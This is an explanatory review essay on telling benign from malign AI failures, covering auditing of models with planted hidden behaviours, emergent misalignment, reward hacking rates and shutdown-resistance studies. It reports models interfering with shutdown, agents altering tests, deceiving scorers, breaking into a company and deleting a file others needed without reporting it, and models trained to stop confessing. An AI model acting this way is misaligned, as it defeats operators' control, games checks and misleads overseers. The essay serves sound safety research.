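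Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool had a second AI model write many openings for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without looking inside the target.

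Tools for examining a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for models with stronger training against confession. In some cases the tools found relevant evidence, but the agent failed to use it. For example, one planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

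Even these success rates may overstate how well the methods would work on ordinarily trained models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject, and found that changes in their internal activity revealed the subject even on unrelated text. It concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many subjects and aims.

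*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. The researchers gave small models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, in seven different ways, and adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk showed up about equally often. Another AI model then tried to identify the quirk from internal activity on unrelated prompts, and was right 41.1 percent of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3 percent when the researchers passed the quirks on by training new models to imitate the first ones. Mixing the quirk into a model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, also tended to make it harder to find.

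The 41.1 percent figure gives Christiano's argument some support, since it means a habit can leave a trace on inputs that don't trigger it. But the method generally worked best when investigators could compare a model with a version from before the quirk was planted, and developers looking for an unplanned goal may have no such version. Planting a quirk can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can make a model less capable and its writing less natural, so results from damaged models may not carry over to others.

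Experiments with planted goals have a deeper limit. Researchers plant a goal by training the model on it, so the computation behind it was necessarily active during training. These experiments can test whether people can read the trace this leaves, but not whether a goal that nobody trained must leave one. An unplanned goal might be harder to find, because it could be spread through abilities the model uses constantly. It might also be easier to find, if it influences much more of the model's behaviour than a planted preference for Italian food does.

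### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

OpenAI researchers studied a case closer to Christiano's argument in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on narrow subjects and found that it then misbehaved much more widely. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

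To find the cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training, which preceded the bad advice. Of its 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, including one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the altered models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes revealed a problem before their behavioural tests did. This fits the claim that misbehaviour in new situations draws on something the model learned earlier.

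However, Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that triggered it, and could compare each model with the original. Someone looking for a hidden goal might have none of these advantages. The misbehaviour was also blatant, whereas a competent system with an unintended goal could give normal answers to the same questions.

### Training away the visible failures

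Once researchers understand a failure, they can write examples of it and train the model to behave differently. Christiano warned that many rounds of this might remove only the failures people can understand. The model would look better to its inspectors with each round, whether or not it had become safer.

Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately produced a version of this. Their training against confession greatly reduced how often the models admitted to their planted behaviours, but the behaviours remained. The experiment shows that a model can stop admitting to a behaviour while continuing it. It doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because they kept some examples of the bad behaviour in the training data to preserve it.

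Christiano advised developers to train against discovered failures only if they have a great deal of faith in their methods for finding them. Developers who lack that faith and discover a potential catastrophe should, in his view, treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

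## Which kind of failure present models show

AI agents have also pursued wrong goals that nobody planted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped and dodged well but usually ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. This kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, is called *goal misgeneralization*.

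The agents clearly meet Christiano's test of competence. They partly meet his test of direction, since their errors all favoured reaching the end of the level, though nothing people value depended on the coin. They don't meet his test of being dangerous without any other hazard, and a developer could fix the fault by varying the coin's position in training. Even this clear example has a benign reading, because an agent that had learned "coins are at the right-hand end" would act much like one that had learned to aim for the end itself, at least until it ran past a coin in plain view.

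### Measuring inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure how much of a language model's error is consistent. They asked whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

Their method was to give a model the same question many times and see whether it made the same mistake. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025 that are now well behind the frontier. The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions; MMLU, a test of general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result. Another set of questions asked about matters such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.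 The researchers normally took at least 30 samples per question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its separate attempts scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error, and it ranges from 0, when the model's errors are perfectly consistent, to 1, when they have no consistent part. For a set of questions, the researchers divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

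Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting the researchers tried. Hard questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning were much less consistent than shorter ones, but about as accurate. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. Averaging several answers helped more, because the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, but an agent can't average over actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

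Results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

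Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their example on Anthropic's alignment blog is a benign failure in Christiano's terms: an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

### A better model can score as more incoherent

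Suppose a model's code passes a single unit test with probability p. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p. Then:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
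| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that passes a test nine times in ten has an error-incoherence score nine times that of a model that passes once in ten, although their results vary equally. The better model's score is higher only because it has much less consistent error. Rising error-incoherence on a single test may therefore just mean that the model is improving.

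Across many tests, error-incoherence can fall as accuracy rises. A model that passes eight tests half the time and always fails two others has an error-incoherence of one third. If a larger model always passes the eight and still always fails the two, its error-incoherence is zero. Something like this may be why larger models became more consistent on easy questions. The single-test arithmetic also doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest, which on a single test would lower error-incoherence, but it rose.

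### Why consistency is a poor sign of a goal

A model that always confuses two drugs with similar names will recommend the same wrong dose every time. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The paper associates that score with misalignment, but this failure is benign because the model is only misinformed.

If the hospital system conceals shortages in one stock count out of ten, and each honest count is a pass, then p is 0.9 and error-incoherence is 0.9. By this measure the system looks like a hot mess, though each concealment may be skilful and serve the same goal. A system that found a different way to cheat on every attempt could look even more erratic.

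Behaviour that seems random can also have a stable cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on AI agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Someone who pooled the two groups would see occasional cheating with no apparent cause.

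### Two critics and a reply

RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, made a related complaint in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). A model with a tiny bias and a slightly less tiny variance would have very high error-incoherence but hardly ever make a mistake, so RobertM argued that the score should not reassure anyone who fears the model might pursue the wrong goal. A rock would be extremely coherent by the same definition. RobertM also argued that most of the experiments showed consistency holding steady or improving with size, that the small imitation models were biased because they lacked ability and not because they had a different goal, and that the paper assumed away models that deceive on purpose.

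In reply, the paper's side agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially of superintelligence. The paper and blog post now use the term error-incoherence, and the post warns that the framework limits what anyone can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The prediction about industrial accidents is still in the abstract.

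Another critic on LessWrong challenged the result for longer reasoning, which RobertM had mostly left alone. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for more of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. If the critic is right, longer reasoning still correlates with more varied answers, but the correlation is weaker evidence about how AI systems fail.

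The experiments give fairly solid evidence that, on tasks with known right answers, these models' mistakes became less repeatable as their work got longer. That counts against the idea that every error comes from a fixed hidden goal. The experiments give no estimate of how often a model fails malignly, because their measure would count some malign failures as variance and some benign ones as bias.

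### Reward hacking

Hägele and colleagues divided bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They thought the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worried that it would dominate wherever developers specify the reward badly.

In *reward hacking*, an agent exploits that gap by scoring well on the measure used to judge a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve, for instance by altering a test instead of repairing the program. This can take skill, and the skill serves an end nobody intended, so it looks malign by Christiano's definition. But the stakes are usually low, and the agent seldom resists correction.

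Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call most examples in the earlier literature benign and note that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They use "benign" to mean that the result was not catastrophic, whereas Christiano uses it to describe how the failure came about. In his sense, a trivial cheat can still be a small malign failure. Marklund and colleagues also argue that these failures are mild because the systems have limited ability, and that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once a system is capable enough.

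Cheating rates vary widely between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the other results, including 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences are meaningless because the uncertainty is wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be noise.

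These figures record what agents did, but the reasons could differ from run to run. In one of Gray Swan's examples, a user asked an agent to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It may have put freeing space ahead of the other team's work. It may equally have failed to check who was using the file, as a hurried new employee might.

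The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) met the same ambiguity in tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a hidden code while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability increased. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood what was allowed. But in other runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

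Most of the harm so far seems small. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and rates about 79 percent as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe. These proportions are a rough guide at best, because the reports are unverified complaints, an AI model sorted them, and only 217 are labeled as reward hacking.

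The stakes also depend on what an agent can reach, and even a petty aim can lead to an attack on a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe the incident as one of several in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into companies from supposedly secure environments.

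Habits learned in harmless settings may carry over to harmful ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks for testing this and reports that the cheating generalised. Researchers trained the models to cheat, so the experiment shows that this spread is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

Correction works less well than the low stakes suggest. Vaid's agents often copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no cheating in view, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. This did not require any agent to resist correction. In the first round, 33 percent of agents cheated without having seen another agent do so, but they had some excuse. Their instructions said that work passing the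 visible tests would be accepted, which an agent could take to mean that only passing mattered.

### Two readings of shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave models a simple task and told them that their machine might be shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. The researchers then made the instruction to allow the shutdown more explicit, going from a polite request to an order that took priority over everything else. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer wording reduced the interference, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed.

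A larger version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It confirms that how clear the instruction is affects whether models obey it. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

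Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the resistance had a simpler explanation than self-preservation. They examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's setting and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model treated as its main goal. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance disappeared when they changed the prompt to make complying with shutdown the explicit priority.

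On the benign reading, the model had two conflicting instructions and ranked them wrongly, then obeyed once someone told it the right order. On the malign reading, it used its ability to defeat a control its operator had put in place so that it could finish a task the operator was willing to abandon. The original instruction was also fairly clear, and a person given a similar one would normally follow it.

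In the online discussion that followed, researchers on both sides agreed that the models were driven mostly by trying to finish the task, more than by a general drive to survive. This doesn't settle whether the failure was benign or malign, since "finish the task whatever the operator says" is also an unintended goal. The researchers still disagreed about what the clearer prompt had done. It may have removed a misunderstanding, or the model may have recognised all along that staying switched on would help it finish, but given that less weight than an explicit order. Both explanations predict that resistance disappears under the new prompt, but they differ on what might happen if further training on long tasks made finishing matter more to the model.

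### Telling confusion from an unintended goal

Researchers can help separate the two explanations by changing only the information the agent has. For example, they could repeat the file-deletion task with a note that another team needs the large file. If the agent now leaves the file alone, it probably deleted it before because it lacked that information. If it still deletes the file, missing information can't be the reason, provided that the agent read and understood the note.

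Researchers can check whether a model understands what the operator would want by describing the situation to fresh copies of it and asking them. If the copies reliably give the right answer and the agent still does the opposite, confusion is a poor explanation for the failure. Asking the agent itself afterwards is less useful because AISI found such reports unreliable.

Researchers can learn more by also changing whether tampering raises the agent's score. Suppose an agent tampers with a test in 40 percent of runs. If a clear prohibition cuts this to 1 percent, most of the tampering came from confusion, or at least from a motive too weak to override an order. But if the rate stays at 38 percent under the prohibition, and falls to 2 percent only when the agent learns that tampering no longer raises its score, then the agent was tampering to raise its score. A merely confused agent would have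 little reason to respond to that change.

Persistence is more ambiguous evidence. AISI saw models try several forbidden methods in a single attempt, which suggests a stable aim, but that aim could be the assigned task, pursued by a model that has misunderstood the rules. Persistence is stronger evidence of a malign failure when the model has shown that it knows the methods are forbidden, and stronger still if it behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

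Some results will stay mixed. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's o3 often cheated even after being told not to, which points to an unintended goal. It also reports that small changes of wording shifted the models' behaviour considerably, which points to confusion. The paper suggests that heavy training on automatically graded tasks might teach a model to act as though every prompt told it to win at all costs. Such a model would be misreading its instructions, but always in the direction of a higher score, so it would be hard to distinguish in practice from a model whose goal was a high score.

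All these comparisons need a failure that happens often enough to count, so they are little help with the one-in-ten-million kind.
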